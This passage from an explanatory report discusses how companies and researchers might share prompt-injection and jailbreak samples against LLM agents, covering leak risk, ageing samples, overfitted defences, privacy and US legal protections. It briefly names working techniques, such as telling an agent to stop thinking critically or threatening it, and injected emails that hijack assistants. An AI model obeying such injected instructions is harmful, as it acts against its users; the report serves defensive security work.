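Two other US schemes are easy to confuse with these. In January 2025, CISA (2025) released a playbook that explains how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and vulnerabilities to the agency and how it will use the reports. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a government clearing house for software flaws that AI models discover. Gold Eagle could handle a problem like the outdated video tool that Microsoft's red team found, because someone can patch it, but there is no such patch for a model's tendency to obey a certain style of email.

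Evidence that sharing makes LLM applications safer is hard to find. Brown says one team's discovery should give the next team a head start, but he gives no figure for attacks prevented or time saved. SAFE has only a draft, and the federal AI-ISAC has nothing to measure yet.

A sharing body could measure the benefit of sharing samples with an experiment. Several members would each train two versions of their detector, one with extra samples of their own and one with the same number of extra samples from other members. Red teams would then attack both versions with techniques that neither collection contained, and the members would count successful attacks and false alarms. If the two versions did equally well, the members could collect more of their own attacks instead of sharing samples to train detectors.

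### Help to attackers and ageing samples

A shared attack can reach criminals through a leak or a dishonest member. A sample with full context is especially useful to them because it shows which defences the attack has already beaten. Restricting release reduces this risk, as does waiting until the affected developer has fixed the flaw. Dziemian and colleagues also described their most widely successful templates only in general terms.

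Keeping attack samples secret gives limited protection, because attackers copy from each other and can find many techniques in published research. But publishing a working attack on a current model can save a criminal hundreds of attempts at finding one. Open release therefore makes most sense for old attacks and already widely known techniques, while new attacks that work on several leading models should first go to the developers who can fix the vulnerabilities.

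Attack samples go out of date quickly, so delays in sharing make them less useful. About a year after Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, its attacks had almost stopped working on the newest Claude models. A company that joins a sharing body may therefore receive a large archive in which few attacks still work.

Attack techniques seem to keep working longer than the specific texts that use them. Two of the three most successful strategies in the arena were telling the agent to stop thinking critically and promising it rewards or threatening it. Dziemian and colleagues note that researchers had described such persuasion long before, and it still worked on some models. Old samples can also show whether a software update has reopened a weakness. The date and model version in each record help recipients tell samples suited to these uses from those that represent current threats. A sharing body that adds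 new samples every month would be more useful than one with a large archive.

### Defences fitted to known attacks

A company might train its model on everything in a shared collection, test it on the same collection, and announce that it blocks 99% of known attacks. The experiments with adaptive attacks showed that such a score is a poor measure of how well the model blocks an attacker who changes the text.

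Sharing could even make this problem worse. If every company trains on the same samples, their products may all be weak against the techniques missing from those samples, and an attacker who finds one could use it against many companies.

Recipients can reduce the problem by holding back whole techniques. For instance, a team could train on every sample except those that pose as part of the user's task, then test on the excluded samples. This is stricter than holding back all the variants of a single attack. The sharing body could also keep some recent attacks private and use them only to test members' products. Both measures would show whether training taught the model anything beyond the attacks in its training data, but neither replaces adaptive attacks on the finished product.

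### Private data and commercial secrets

A sample from a real attack may contain the user's email, customers' names and the document the attacker wanted. The company usually can't share this material, and the user never agreed to have it shared. The team can replace it with invented names and figures before sharing the record. Shi and colleagues built their tests of Gemini entirely from generated conversations, so a context can be realistic without containing confidential data.

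Editing can break the attack, however, if it worked partly because it mentioned a real project or colleague. The team should rerun the edited version and report how often it works. If it no longer works, the team can still share a description of the technique.

Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. A full record reveals which model the company uses, how it writes its prompts and which detector failed. This may embarrass the company or help a competitor. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that some large technology companies hesitated to share sensitive information when the White House asked them about AI and cybersecurity in spring 2026. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed incidents involving their agents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

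The AIUC co-founders propose anonymous reporting. They cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people report safety incidents and near misses in confidence, and CyberAcuView, through which insurers pool data on cyber risks. A company could similarly explain what its agent did and which safeguards failed without giving its name.

Anonymity makes the reports harder to use, though. Recipients can't ask follow-up questions, and three reports of one incident may look like three incidents. If only one company sells a certain kind of agent, leaving out its name won't do much to hide its identity. A trusted intermediary could solve most of this by learning who the contributors are and removing their names before it passes the samples on. SAFE's promise of independent governance would matter because few companies would report their failures to a body controlled by a competitor.

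### Legal risk

A company that reports an attack may give customers or regulators evidence to use against it. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and the government, and protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Congress passed the law before LLM applications existed, but a malicious email that hijacked an assistant would presumably count as a threat indicator.

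The protection may not last, because Congress has repeatedly extended the law for short periods, most recently to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House voted to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, but that an attempt to begin debate on the Senate's version failed in July by 50 votes to 46. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) adds that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee on homeland security, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech. Companies are unlikely to build a permanent system for sharing samples while Congress renews the law for only a few months at a time.

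Other protections have weakened too. The Department of Homeland Security has revived a council in which companies and officials discuss threats to critical infrastructure. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, participants no longer have the protection from some liability that the earlier council gave them. CNA reports that the White House's AI task force met on 12 November 2026 and discussed how critical industries could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes notes that the task force discussed options but created no new protection.

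Independent researchers face a different risk, because they may have to attack someone else's product to obtain a sample. A law that protects sharing does not necessarily protect the attack. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop developers from suing researchers or closing their accounts for breaking the terms of use.

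Testing is much safer for researchers who have permission in advance. Anthropic's bounty and Gray Swan's competitions told participants which systems they could attack, so they did not have to guess how the owner would react. Aim Labs had no such contest for EchoLeak, but its private report still led to a repair, partly because Aim is a security company and the vendor is used to such reports. A student who finds a similar flaw in a small company's assistant may reasonably decide not to report it.

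SAFE's draft would leave existing legal and contractual obligations in place, so it would presumably not help that student. Developers could help by publishing rules for good-faith testing and promising not to sue or ban anyone who follows them. The rules would also have to cover when a researcher may share a sample with other companies whose products might have the same flaw.
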